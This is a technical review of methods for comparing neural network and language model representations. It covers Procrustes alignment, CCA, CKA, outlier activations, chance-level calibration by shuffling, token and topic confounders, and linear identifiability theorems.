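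Procrustes alignment weights directions by their variance. If directions holding a share p of each model's variance have nothing in common and the rest match perfectly, the score is 1 − p. Two models can therefore score 0.95 with any number of completely unrelated directions, as long as those directions hold only 5% of each model's variance. A low score does not rule out shared concepts either. In the second example, a linear sentiment probe fitted on A would have an exact counterpart in B.

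Williams and colleagues connect the two methods through partial whitening. Their formula multiplies the centred activations by αI + (1 − α)S^(−1/2), where α is between 0 and 1 and S is the model's covariance matrix, and then applies Procrustes alignment. This changes a principal component's standard deviation from r to αr + (1 − α). At α = 1, the activations are unchanged, so the result is ordinary Procrustes. At α = 0, every component has standard deviation 1, the singular values are the canonical correlations, and the score for models of equal width is the mean of these correlations.

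| Score | Shared axis has high variance | Both axes shared, variances swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Procrustes (α = 1) | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Partial whitening, α = 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| Partial whitening, α = 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Mean canonical correlation (α = 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The order of the two examples reverses between α = 0.5 and α = 0.1, so if a study reports partial whitening at a single α, that choice may have determined the result. The effect of an intermediate α also depends on the units of the activations. If every activation were 100 times larger, α = 0.5 would give almost the same result as ordinary Procrustes. Both models' activations therefore need a common scale before whitening.

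Williams and colleagues developed this family, which they call generalised shape metrics, to compare large collections of networks. A proper distance has to satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that two networks that are each close to a third can't be far from each other. The arccosine of the score satisfies it for every α, but 1 minus the score can violate it. Using 1 minus the Procrustes score, Williams and colleagues found violations for 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions and about 10% of 100,000 pairs of image-recognition networks. The choice of distance matters when clustering models into families, and the two versions produced different clusterings of the brain regions.

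### Models of different widths

Procrustes alignment requires paired inputs, but there are two simple ways to handle models of different widths. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists equal widths among the method's requirements, which it considers prohibitive for comparing different architectures.

Zero padding adds columns of zeros to the narrower model's activations. Comparing Pythia-160m with Gemma-2-2B, for example, means adding 1,536 zero columns to Pythia's 768. The padding doesn't change the norms or the non-zero singular values, so the formula for the score still applies. The fitted R places Pythia's activations in the best-fitting 768-dimensional subspace of Gemma's space, and any variance in Gemma's activations outside this subspace lowers the score. If both models' activations are fully whitened first, the score cannot exceed √(768/2304) = 0.58, even when all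 768 canonical correlations are 1.

The other way is to project each model's activations onto the same number of principal components. This removes low-variance directions, which can raise or lower the score. Keeping one component per model raises the score in the first example from 0.99 to 1, because only the shared axis remains. It lowers the score in the second from 0.20 to 0, because A keeps sentiment and B keeps formality. A study that uses projection should report how much variance it kept in each model and whether the score changes with the number of components.

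### Evidence for and against weighting by variance

Kornblith and colleagues tested whether similarity scores can find corresponding layers in ten image-recognition networks, which had the same architecture but were trained from different random starts. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another. Linear CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, while the mean canonical correlation did so 1.4% of the time. So CCA lost useful information by discarding variance. Linear CKA did not have this advantage on transformers, where all the scores did reasonably well and the mean squared canonical correlation was among the best.

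Restricting the map to a rotation can also improve the matching of individual items, even when it increases the error. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) aligned language models trained separately, each on a single language. After a Procrustes rotation, the nearest activation in the other model was the correct counterpart 88.7% of the time, against 0.2% without alignment. Affine maps fitted the activations more closely, with a mean squared error of 0.439 against 0.689 for the rotation, but retrieved fewer correct counterparts. The paper's explanation is that a rotation preserves angles, while an affine map distorts them to reduce the error. Least squares also shrinks the components it predicts poorly, which may bring different items closer together.

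These results concern whole activations. Single concepts could still lie in directions with so little variance that they barely affect the fit, and *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) provides some evidence that they do. The study's original question was whether whitening improves the transfer of concept directions between languages within the same model. It covered 17 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and four language pairs, three of them without English. The whitening used the covariance of the unembedding matrix, which converts the final activation into a score for every token. An earlier theory had proposed this covariance as the natural way to measure angles between concepts.

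Whitening beat plain Procrustes in 50.3% of cases. As a control, Acharya and colleagues repeated the test with made-up covariance matrices that had the same eigenvalues as the real ones but random eigenvectors. These beat plain Procrustes in 51.0% of cases, which was not significantly different (p = 0.95). They attribute any benefit of whitening to damping high-variance directions in general. But whitening won only about as often as expected by chance, so there was little benefit to explain. The test also doesn't settle whether CCA-style whitening would help, because that uses the covariance of the activations.

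The low-variance result comes from the same analysis. For each of 27 concepts, Acharya and colleagues averaged the difference between the final-layer activations of paired words and measured how the squared length of that average was distributed over the eigenvectors of the unembedding covariance. Starting from the highest-variance eigenvector, the eigenvectors needed to cover half of a concept direction's squared length account for 92.6% of the total variance on average, compared with 75.8% for random directions. Concept directions leaned towards low variance in all 17 models relative to an even spread, but random directions do too. In the fairer comparison, concept directions leaned further towards low variance than random directions in 13 of the 17 models. The exceptions were two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE.

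Subtracting the activations of paired words could create this pattern by cancelling the high-variance components they share. However, sparse-autoencoder features and linear probes, which involve no subtraction, also tended to lie in low-variance directions in the models where Acharya and colleagues tested them. The high-variance directions may carry more grammatical information. In six of eight models, the top tenth of directions by variance predicted parts of speech better than the bottom tenth. The bottom tenth did better in both Qwen 2.5 models, and also in the two models tested on Chinese.

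The bottom tenth held only 1.5 to 2.6% of the variance. If activation variance were distributed the same way, two models could differ completely in that tenth and still have a Procrustes score of 0.97. The estimate depends on this assumption because Acharya and colleagues measured variance in the unembedding matrix and left activation covariances for later work. Their concepts were also mostly single-word contrasts, so the result may not extend to concepts like honesty or sarcasm.

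Harvey and colleagues prove that a small Procrustes distance between two suitably normalised sets of activations guarantees a small average difference between what optimal linear read-outs decode from them. Because this average covers many targets, it can be small even when the decoded sentiment differs substantially. To test whether models A and B share a sentiment direction, one should rotate A's direction with the fitted map and correlate its projections on held-out texts with those from B's own sentiment direction. Because the map is a rotation, the test works for both read-outs and displacements.

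### When a few coordinates dominate the fit

The first example is more realistic than it may look, because some residual-stream coordinates can take extreme values, known as massive activations. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest in Llama-3-8B were 30 to 40. In models with such outliers, one or two principal components can explain 50 to 90% of the variance in the middle layers, whereas models without them need hundreds.

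These values often occur at the first token of a text, regardless of its content. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B, the activation containing the outlier points in nearly the same direction for different inputs and stays almost unchanged through the middle layers. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tried to remove the outlier by giving small models a separate, protected channel for their answer, but the outlier formed again inside that channel. A large first-token coordinate in two models may therefore well be a real similarity between them, but it is not evidence that they share a sentiment direction.

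One such coordinate can give two otherwise unrelated models a high Procrustes score. Suppose each model has 768 coordinates, of which 767 have variance 1 and are unrelated to anything in the other model. In both models, the last coordinate is 1,000 at the first token of a text and 0 elsewhere, and one row in 100 comes from a first token. This coordinate has variance 9,900 out of a total of 10,667, so the Procrustes score is 9,900/10,667 = 0.93. The first canonical correlation is 1 and the rest are 0, so the mean canonical correlation is 1/768, or about 0.001.

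The calculation already includes centring, but this does not solve the problem. Centring removes whatever is the same in every row, so it would remove the outlier if every row came from a first token. When only some rows contain the outlier, centring subtracts 10 from the whole column and leaves the variance at 9,900.

Averaging over all the tokens of a text can be worse. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that simple averaging produced cosines of about 1.000 for almost any pair of words, including random pairs, because one early token dominated the average, so the study excluded the first position. If the first token is included, centring doesn't fully remove its effect, because an outlier of 1,000 adds 100 to the average of a 10-token text but only 10 to that of a 100-token text. Two models could then appear to agree because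 both averages depend on text length.

Clipping caps extreme values, and the result depends on the cap. In the example, a cap of five standard deviations from the coordinate's own mean lowers the score only to 0.77, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation that sets the cap. A cap of 5 on every coordinate, five times the typical standard deviation, lowers the score to almost zero.

Some studies remove the coordinate altogether. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) set one huge coordinate to zero before comparing directions for negation across four languages, after finding that it substantially inflated the cosines between those directions in two Gemma 3 models.

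Clipping and deletion can also remove information. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) examined strongly activated coordinates in Gemma-2-2B that matter for particular subjects, and found that some reached their highest values mostly on mathematical terms. Clipping and deletion also depend on the coordinate axes, so rotating one model's activations before clipping would change the score, even though rotations should not affect Procrustes alignment.

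"Normalising" can refer to three operations. Dividing a whole matrix by its norm is part of the score's definition and has no effect on outliers. Scaling each coordinate to variance 1 reduces the score in the example to 1/768, but this is partial whitening and again depends on the axes. Scaling each row to length 1 and then centring reduces the score to about 0.01, because a first token then counts no more than any other token. Row scaling is compatible with rotations, but it discards any information the model stores in the length of its activations.

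For token-level comparisons, the simplest precaution is to leave out first tokens, which removes all the spurious agreement in the example. Outliers can also occur elsewhere, so a second precaution is to check how much of each model's variance lies in its few largest coordinates and recompute the score without them. If the score falls from 0.93 to near zero, the original fit came almost entirely from matching outliers.

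## Why an optimised score is high by chance, and how to correct it

CCA and Procrustes alignment both search a large class of maps for the one that gives the highest agreement. With many coordinates and few inputs, the search finds high agreement even between two unrelated models. The chance level depends on the models' widths, the number of inputs and the measure, so a canonical correlation of 0.4 may be strong evidence of agreement in one comparison and no evidence in another.

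### Chance levels for unrelated models

Hotelling treated canonical correlations as cosines of angles between two subspaces, which explains why the first correlation is exactly 1 when the widths add up to more than n. The two models' subspaces must then share a line, just as two planes through the origin of three-dimensional space must, because their dimensions add up to more than three. With more inputs, the subspaces need not overlap, but they can still come close.

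*Spurious Information in Large Markets* (2026), a paper on financial data, gives the limit for large samples. Let c be model A's width divided by n and c′ be model B's width divided by n, with c + c′ below 1. If the models are unrelated, the largest squared canonical correlation in the sample tends to

(√(c(1 − c′)) + √(c′(1 − c)))².

When both models have width d, this simplifies to 4(d/n)(1 − d/n). The limit is the upper edge of Wachter's law, a 1980 result that gives the distribution of all the sample canonical correlations when the true ones are zero.

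For two unrelated models of width 4,096, the width of Llama 3 8B, the first canonical correlation is about 0.98 with 10,000 inputs, 0.40 with 100,000 and 0.13 with a million, and it falls to 0.1 at about 1.6 million. For Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2B, the chance level is 0.70 with 10,000 inputs. Wachter's law also gives a lower edge, of 0.22 here, so even the weakest of the 768 pairs of read-outs would appear correlated.

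Activations are not normally distributed, but the law does not require them to be. *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) states the law for independent entries with slightly more than four finite moments, which rules out only very heavy tails. Correlations between the coordinates of one model make no difference, because CCA gives the same result after any invertible linear map. However, the law does require the rows to be independent of each other, and rows for tokens from the same text are not.

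Kornblith and colleagues' result about models with at least as many coordinates as inputs has a short proof. Suppose the two models' activations form invertible n by n matrices X and Y. Multiplying X by X⁻¹Y gives Y, so a measure that is unaffected by invertible linear maps cannot distinguish the two models. They add that some image networks have layers with more neurons than training examples, so a valid comparison could need more data than training did.

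Chance inflates the score even when the models really do agree. *Canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional Gaussian vectors* analyses two sets of variables with a few true correlations among many zeros. A true correlation is detectable in the largest sample correlations only if it exceeds a threshold. For two models of equal width, the threshold is √(c/(1 − c)), where c is the width divided by the number of inputs. At width 4,096, it is 0.21 with 100,000 inputs and 0.83 with 10,000. Below the threshold, the largest sample correlation is the same as for unrelated models. Above it, the sample value is still too high. With 100,000 inputs, a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.56. With 10,000, a true correlation of 0.9 appears as 0.986, compared with 0.984 for unrelated models. Two trained language models probably share more than a few dimensions, so these figures are only a guide,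 but 10,000 inputs are still far too few at this width.

Even when the first canonical correlation is far above chance, later ones may not be. *Approximate null distribution of the largest root in multivariate analysis* (2010) gives a conservative test for how many exceed chance. To check for more than s true correlations, the test compares the (s + 1)th sample correlation with the largest one expected by chance after reducing one side's width by s. In the paper's example, with about 140 samples and a handful of variables, the squared correlations were 0.923, 0.554, 0.056 and 0.008. The 99% threshold for the largest was 0.184, and permutation tests supported the paper's conclusions.

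The other measures have their own chance levels. *Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024), a review, shows that the squared canonical correlations are the eigenvalues of the product of the projections onto the two subspaces. Their sum is therefore the trace of that product, so for unrelated models their mean is on average the wider model's width divided by n − 1. For linear CKA, the chance level is about d/(n + d) if every direction has the same variance. For the Procrustes score, it is about 0.85√(d/n) when d is much smaller than n. For the overlap between lists of k nearest neighbours, it is k/(n − 1), whatever the widths. The table gives these levels for two unrelated models of width 4,096 whose activations have equal variance in every direction.

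| Inputs | First canonical correlation | Mean squared canonical correlation | Procrustes score | Linear CKA | Neighbour overlap (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.13 | 0.004 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.00001 |

The Procrustes and CKA columns show worst-case chance levels. Both measures weight directions by variance, so their chance levels depend on the effective number of dimensions. For CKA, this is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances of the principal components. If one component holds 90% of the variance, this number is at most 1.23, and the chance level of CKA is close to zero even with a thousand inputs. CCA whitens the activations first, so its chance level depends on the full width.

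### Measuring the chance level by shuffling

These formulas apply only to particular measures and ways of preparing the data. Gröger, Wen and Brbić, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose measuring the chance level directly. They shuffle the rows of Y, so that model A's activation for one input is paired with model B's activation for another, and recompute the score. Shuffling breaks the correspondence between the models but leaves each model's activations unchanged. The scores from many shuffles form the permutation null.

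To calibrate a score s, one pools it with the K shuffled scores, sorts them, and takes the value τ below which about 95% of them lie. With 200 shuffles, τ is the 191st of the 201 values. The calibrated score is

s_cal = max(0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ)).

The corrected score is 0 for any raw score up to τ and 1 for perfect agreement. One can also compute a p-value by counting the shuffled scores that are at least as high as s, adding one, and dividing by K + 1. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles. For CKA and neighbour overlap, each shuffle only relabels a table computed once, but CCA and Procrustes need a new matrix decomposition for each shuffle.

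In tests on synthetic noise, with 128 to 4,096 samples and widths from 128 to 2,048, most measures' raw scores rose with width, while the calibrated scores stayed at zero. The false-positive rate was at most 5%. This also held for heavy-tailed noise, which matters for activations with extreme values.

Gröger and colleagues call the effect of width on raw scores the width confounder, and describe it as proportional to d/n for both CKA and Procrustes. For the Procrustes score defined earlier, the square is proportional to d/n and the score itself grows with √(d/n), which is why its chance levels in the table are so much higher than those of CKA. The confounder also affects models that share part of their signal. In one of their examples, the true CKA between two such models is below 1, but if the number of inputs stays fixed, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the width grows, however small the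 shared part is. This effect alone can look like convergence in a comparison between models of increasing size.

A calibrated score shows whether agreement exceeds chance, but it doesn't estimate the true agreement or recover information that the sample lacks. In the case above where a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.56, τ is about 0.40 and the calibrated score is only 0.27. With 10,000 inputs, even a true correlation of 0.9 would get a calibrated score of roughly 0.2, because τ is so close to 1 that it leaves little room for a higher score.

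Using more inputs solves the problem more fully. Held-out scores also help, because the correlation between read-outs fitted to unrelated models scatters around zero on new inputs, typically with size 1/√m for m independent test inputs, regardless of the models' widths. Another option is to correct the estimate itself. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) shows that the usual sample estimates of Procrustes-type distances are biased and can converge slowly, and proposes an estimator with less bias but more variance.

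### Searching over layers

Fitting the alignment already searches for a high score, and reporting only the best of all layer pairs adds a second search that inflates the score further. Gröger and colleagues call this further inflation the depth confounder, because deeper models provide more pairs to choose from. They prove that if the chance scores have a common mean and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected maximum over M pairs exceeds that mean by at most σ(√(2 ln M) + 1/√(2 ln M)).

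The bound is 3.1σ for the 36 layer pairs of two six-layer models and 4.0σ for the 1,092 pairs of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The number of pairs therefore matters less than the width, particularly in large samples, where σ is small. Neighbouring layers also resemble each other, which reduces the effective number of comparisons. However, the bound assumes the same average chance score for every pair. In real models, some layers spread their variance over more directions than others, and a search using CKA or Procrustes tends to pick those layers even when the models are unrelated.

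Correcting for the search requires repeating it within each shuffle. The same shuffle applies to all the layers of model B, and the highest resulting score becomes one value in the null distribution. The reported maximum is then compared with these maxima, using the same formula as before. Gröger and colleagues found that calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the highest calibrated score still inflated the result in synthetic models with up to 128 layers, whereas calibrating the maximum did not.

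The same reasoning applies to any other choice made after seeing the scores, such as the number of principal components or the cap on extreme values. If a researcher tries five caps and reports the best result, the shuffled data must go through all five as well.

### What happened to the Platonic trend

Gröger and colleagues applied their method to the main evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the finding that better language models are more similar to vision models. Using 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images, they compared 12 language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with vision models from five families, 204 pairs in all. The models' widths ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs. For each pair, they took the highest score over all layers, as Huh and colleagues had done, and correlated these scores with a ranking of the language models by capability.

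| Measure | Model pairs | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 204 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 204 | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 48 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 204 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 204 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Much of the trend in CKA and Procrustes therefore came from larger models having more coordinates and more layers. The trend in neighbour overlap remained, and comparing video models with language models gave the same pattern. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours rather than on the overall geometry, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They also found that a version of CKA sensitive only to very short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models agreed on which inputs are close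 together but not on how close they are.

These results concern how similarity changes with capability, and they do not show that the similarity itself is an artefact. All 204 pairs were significantly more similar than shuffled data at the 5% level, for both the global and the neighbour measures. Most had a p-value of about 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles. For linear CKA, the calibrated correlation of 0.45 is weaker than 0.86 but not zero. The Procrustes result is the least certain, because the method needs so much computation that it was limited to 12 language models and 4 vision models from one family, DINOv2.

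None of the pairs consists of two language models, so the re-analysis does not show how much Pythia and Gemma have in common. It also used few inputs for such wide models. Two language models can both be run on a million tokens, which makes the chance level of CKA negligible at most widths. The correction would then be small, and the trend with capability could turn out differently. The neighbour measure has a chance level of only about 0.01 with 1,024 inputs and k = 10, so there was little to correct and its survival is less surprising.

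### Tokens from the same document

Shuffling gives a valid null only if the rows are exchangeable, meaning that any pairing of rows would be equally likely if the models were unrelated. Tokens from the same document break this condition because their activations resemble each other.

Shuffling individual tokens makes the chance level look too low, because tokens from the same document have similar activations. As an extreme example, suppose two unrelated models of width 4,096 each assign a random vector to every document and use it for all the tokens in that document. If we take 100 tokens from each of 10,000 documents, we get a million rows but only 10,000 distinct ones, so the first canonical correlation is about 0.98. Shuffling individual tokens gives a null of about 0.13, as we would expect for a million independent rows, so the calibrated score is still 0.98. The error would be smaller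 for real activations, which vary within a document.

Shuffling whole documents solves this problem. The shuffle pairs model A's activations for one document with model B's activations for another, token by token, so each document must contribute the same number of tokens. In the extreme case above, the null rises to 0.98 and the calibrated score falls to about zero. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles like this for grouped samples, although their own experiments did not need them because each image and caption formed one row.

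Shuffling whole documents also preserves each token's position. In an earlier example, two unrelated models had a Procrustes score of 0.93 because each had a coordinate with a huge value at the first token of every text. A token-level shuffle breaks up the pairs of first tokens, so the null is low and the 0.93 appears to be real agreement. A document-level shuffle keeps first tokens paired with first tokens, so the null is also about 0.93 and the calibrated score is close to zero.

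One can also shuffle tokens only within their own document, so that the null keeps any agreement that comes from the document's topic or style. A score above this null shows that the models also represent differences between tokens in the same document similarly. This shuffle does not preserve position, so first tokens should be left out.

Documents may be dependent too, because web text contains copies, templates and many pages from the same site. Near-duplicates should be in the same group.

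### Both models read the same words

Even a correct shuffle tests only whether the models have any relationship. Two language models that process the same text will almost always pass, because both models' activations depend on the same tokens. This dependence is real, so neither more data nor a held-out set of documents removes it.

For example, suppose two untrained models of width 4,096 each assign independent random vectors to the same 50,000 words, and all words are equally common. The words take the place of the inputs in Wachter's law, so the first canonical correlation is 2√(0.082 × 0.918) = 0.55. Collecting more tokens will not bring it below this value. Real word frequencies are very uneven, which would raise the correlation because a read-out can concentrate on a few common words. Although neither model has learned anything, a linear read-out of one correlates at 0.55 or more with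 a linear read-out of the other, on new texts as well as those used to find the read-outs.

Training does not remove the influence of word forms. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined nine language models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters and found that, at every layer of every model, sharing a word form made two representations more similar than sharing a meaning did. The paper compared representations only within each model. But if two models both place the occurrences of "bank" close together, they will agree on many distances and neighbours for that reason alone.

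#### Untrained networks

One control is to repeat the whole analysis on networks with the same architecture and tokenizer but random weights. If the untrained pair scores nearly as high as the trained pair, most of the agreement comes from the text and the architecture. In image networks, Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA was much higher between trained networks than between trained and untrained ones, so learning contributed to the similarity there.

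*Perturbation* (2026) shows that the apparent structure in untrained language models comes from repeated tokens. It measures how far a change made to a model for one item transfers to other items. In untrained models, when items shared a token, the average transfer was 2.6 within a linguistic class and 3.3 between classes. Without a shared token, the averages were −0.12 and −0.08. Training increased transfer within classes and reduced it between them.

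The control networks should have their own random seeds. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) found that a trained model's word vectors still correlated with their random starting values, especially for nouns, verbs and other content words. A trained model may therefore resemble its untrained version partly because they share starting values, and two models trained from the same seed may resemble each other for the same reason.

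An untrained network may still be too weak a control. Training can make a model represent word identity more clearly, or more strongly relative to other information. Comparing against an untrained model would then underestimate how much of the trained models' agreement comes from word identity.

#### Token-identity baselines

A more direct control is to replace model A's activations with a lookup table that gives every occurrence of a token the same vector, such as A's average activation for that token in separate texts. If model B's activations match the table as well as they match A's, the score is no evidence that the two models share anything about context. Using A's input embeddings as the table would be simpler, but *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* reports that the effect of word form does not come only from the embeddings, so this table could correct for too little.

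A stricter shuffle swaps rows only with other rows for the same token. It might pair model A's activation for "bank" in a text about rivers with model B's activation for "bank" in a text about loans. This null keeps all the agreement due to the current token, so a score above it has to come from context. A token that occurs only once cannot be swapped and keeps its true pairing in the null, so such tokens are best left out of both the score and the null.

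Researchers can also fit the map on some words and test it on held-out ones. In the example with random word vectors, the held-out correlation would be about zero, because a map fitted to some random vectors does not predict the others. A map between trained models would pass this test only if it captured something that different words have in common.

#### Removing the similarity of the inputs

In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) treat the similarity of the inputs as a confounder and remove it by regression. They compute a table of similarities between the raw inputs, subtract the best-fitting multiple of it from each model's own similarity table, and compute CKA on what remains.

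They illustrate the problem with the first layer of an image network. Two copies made useless by random noise in all their weights had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and its fine-tuned version. After the correction, the values were 0.43 and 0.72, so the order reversed. The illustration used only 20 images, so some of the 0.99 could be due to the width confounder. When Gröger and colleagues passed structureless random inputs through unrelated random networks, CKA rose with width but its calibrated value stayed at zero. Real images and texts have structure that even a random network can preserve, and shuffling does not remove the resulting agreement.

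In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared 50 image networks trained on one dataset with a network trained on another, and counted how many of these pairs scored above the range for random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks, every pair did with corrected CKA. With ordinary CKA, none or 28% did, depending on how the random networks were made. From the fifth block on, almost no pairs scored above the range with any measure. The networks may differ in their later layers, since the datasets contain different classes of image. But the correction assumes that input similarity has a simple additive effect, which becomes less plausible with depth.

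The one test on text used XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, fine-tuned separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian. Cui and colleagues expected fine-tuning to change the model more for languages that a classifier could easily distinguish from English. The rank correlation with this expected order was −0.36 for ordinary CKA and 0.92 for corrected CKA, a large improvement, but the test covered only four languages. Another test examined whether similar image networks have similar accuracy on distorted images, and there the correction raised the average rank correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145.

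The method works on tables of similarities, so it does not apply directly to CCA or Procrustes. The equivalent for those methods is to predict each model's activations from the current token, and perhaps its neighbours, and then align the residuals. This can also remove part of a direction that the models share. For example, "wonderful" is positive in most contexts, so regressing on token identity would remove much of a shared sentiment direction. A low score on the residuals therefore does not show that the models lack a common direction, but a high held-out score is good evidence that they share something beyond individual words.

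#### Splitting by topic

Topics can produce agreement between models, just as individual words can. If the texts are news, recipes and computer code, a few read-outs that separate these categories will correlate almost perfectly between any two competent models. Splitting the data by document does not prevent this, because all three categories appear in both halves.

A stricter test is to fit the map on some topics, such as news and recipes, and test it on another, such as fiction. Read-outs that only separate news from recipes will vary little within fiction, which leaves little to correlate. A lower score may mean that the original agreement was about topic, or that the best map between the models differs from one kind of text to another. Refitting the map on part of the fiction and testing it on the rest can distinguish these cases. If the score recovers, the models agree on fiction, but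 through a different map.

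## Mathematical reasons to expect agreement up to a linear map

Models trained on similar text learn to make similar predictions. If a model's predictions determined its activations up to a linear map, then any two models that predict alike would have activations related by a linear map. Some theorems prove this for the last layer, but the basic ones assume that the two models' predictions are exactly equal. For the middle layers, the main argument comes from a symmetry of the transformer architecture.

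### Equal outputs and the last layer

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved the basic result for models that score each possible output with a dot product, as GPT-2 and most later language models do. Let a be model A's activation after the last layer and the final normalisation, and let g_y be the unembedding vector for token y. The probability that y comes next is

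p(y) = exp(g_y·a) / Σ_z exp(g_z·a).

Model B has activation b and unembedding vectors g′_y. Suppose that both models have width d and give every token the same probability after every text. Suppose also that one can choose d pairs of tokens for which the differences g_y − g_z are linearly independent in both models. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition. It requires at least d + 1 tokens, and GPT-2 small has about 50,000 tokens for 768 coordinates. The theorem then states that b = Ma for every text, where M is a single invertible matrix. The proof is short:

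1. Take the log of the ratio of two tokens' probabilities. The sum in the denominator cancels, which leaves log p(y) − log p(z) = (g_y − g_z)·a.
2. The models have equal probabilities, so (g_y − g_z)·a = (g′_y − g′_z)·b for every text and every pair of tokens.
3. Make the d differences from model A the columns of a matrix L, and those from model B the columns of L′. The d equations become Lᵀa = L′ᵀb.
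4. Both matrices are invertible by the diversity condition, so b = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀa, and M = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ.

The unembedding differences transform in the same way as read-outs, so (M⁻¹)ᵀ maps each one in A to its counterpart in B. If A compares "good" with "bad" by projecting its activations onto g_good − g_bad, B has a read-out that gives the same number for every text.

M can be any invertible matrix, not just a rotation. Replacing a with Ma and every g_y with (M⁻¹)ᵀg_y leaves every probability unchanged. In an earlier example, two models stored sentiment and formality at opposite scales, with canonical correlations of 1 and a Procrustes score of 0.20. Those models could make identical predictions if they had suitable unembedding vectors.

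The formula for M contains only unembedding vectors, so researchers can compute the map without fitting it to activations. The agreement they measure is therefore not an upper bound obtained by optimising the map. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) builds a dissimilarity score this way, by averaging the map's error over all choices of tokens.

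Roeder and colleagues tested the theorem on the four sizes of GPT-2. They ran about 2,000 sentences through each model and applied SVCCA with 16 to 768 principal components. The last layers correlated much more strongly than three earlier layers did. Chance is unlikely to explain this order, because every layer was compared using the same number of components and inputs. But the theorem does not strictly apply to these models, because they differ in width and in their predictions. It also does not imply that earlier layers must agree less.

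*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) compared two Pythia-160M models that differed only in their training run. The average error, as a share of the diameter of the activation space, was 0.219 after the best reordering of coordinates, 0.150 after the best rotation and rescaling, and 0.131 after the best linear map. Rotation and rescaling thus achieved almost four-fifths of the linear map's improvement over reordering, so the two models' geometries were more alike than the theorem requires.

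### Linear properties that equivalent models share

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) proved a more general theorem in *All or None* that covers models of different widths and drops the diversity condition. Without that condition, the final activation may have a component perpendicular to all the unembedding differences, and distorting that component, even non-linearly, doesn't change the output probabilities. The paper isolates the subspace that does affect the output and calls its dimension the model's effective complexity. Two models with equal outputs have the same effective complexity, and an invertible linear map relates the parts of their activations that lie in these subspaces. A model of width 2,304 can therefore match the outputs of a model of width 768 only if it uses at most 768 dimensions for prediction.

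Marconato and colleagues then examine which linear properties all models with the same outputs must share. Suppose one appends the question "Is the text written in English?" to a text. In some models, this may change the relevant part of the final activation by an affine map. If so, a linear read-out of the activation for the original text predicts the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after the question. If one model has this property, every model with the same outputs has it too, provided that the directions involved lie in the subspaces that affect the output. The same reasoning applies to a question about sentiment. The theorem does not show that any model has such a read-out.

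Directions that are parallel in one model are guaranteed to be parallel in an equivalent model only within the subspace that affects the output. For example, the difference between the unembedding vectors for "easy" and "easiest" may be parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the subspace, this happens exactly when the log-ratio of the first pair's probabilities is a fixed multiple of the second pair's after every text. Equivalent models give the same probabilities, so they share this property. Outside the subspace, the differences can stop being parallel without changing the outputs. Yet researchers often see parallel differences in plots of principal components, where large distortions outside the subspace would hide them. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the diversity condition may hold in practice, or that training tends to produce some equivalent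 models rather than others. In the second case, the theorem would not explain part of the observed regularity.

Both theorems apply only to models with the same vocabulary, which excludes pairs such as Pythia and Gemma. Marconato and colleagues conjecture that a version of their result holds for the tokens that two vocabularies share.

### Nearly equal outputs

No two separately trained models have exactly equal outputs. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the KL divergence between two models can be as close to zero as one likes while their final activations remain far from linearly related.

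Their construction rearranges the labels. A simple version has two coordinates and four equally common labels. Model A places the unembedding vectors for cat, dog, ship and truck at successive quarter turns around a circle of radius 10. Model B uses the order cat, ship, dog, truck. In both models, each input's activation has length 1 and points towards the correct label. Both models give the correct label a probability of 0.9999, and the KL divergence between their outputs is about 0.0005. But the activations for cat and ship point in opposite directions in A and are perpendicular in B. A linear map keeps opposite vectors opposite, so no linear map takes A's activations to B's. The canonical correlations between the two sets of activations are 1 and 0. Increasing the radius pushes the KL divergence towards zero without changing the activations.

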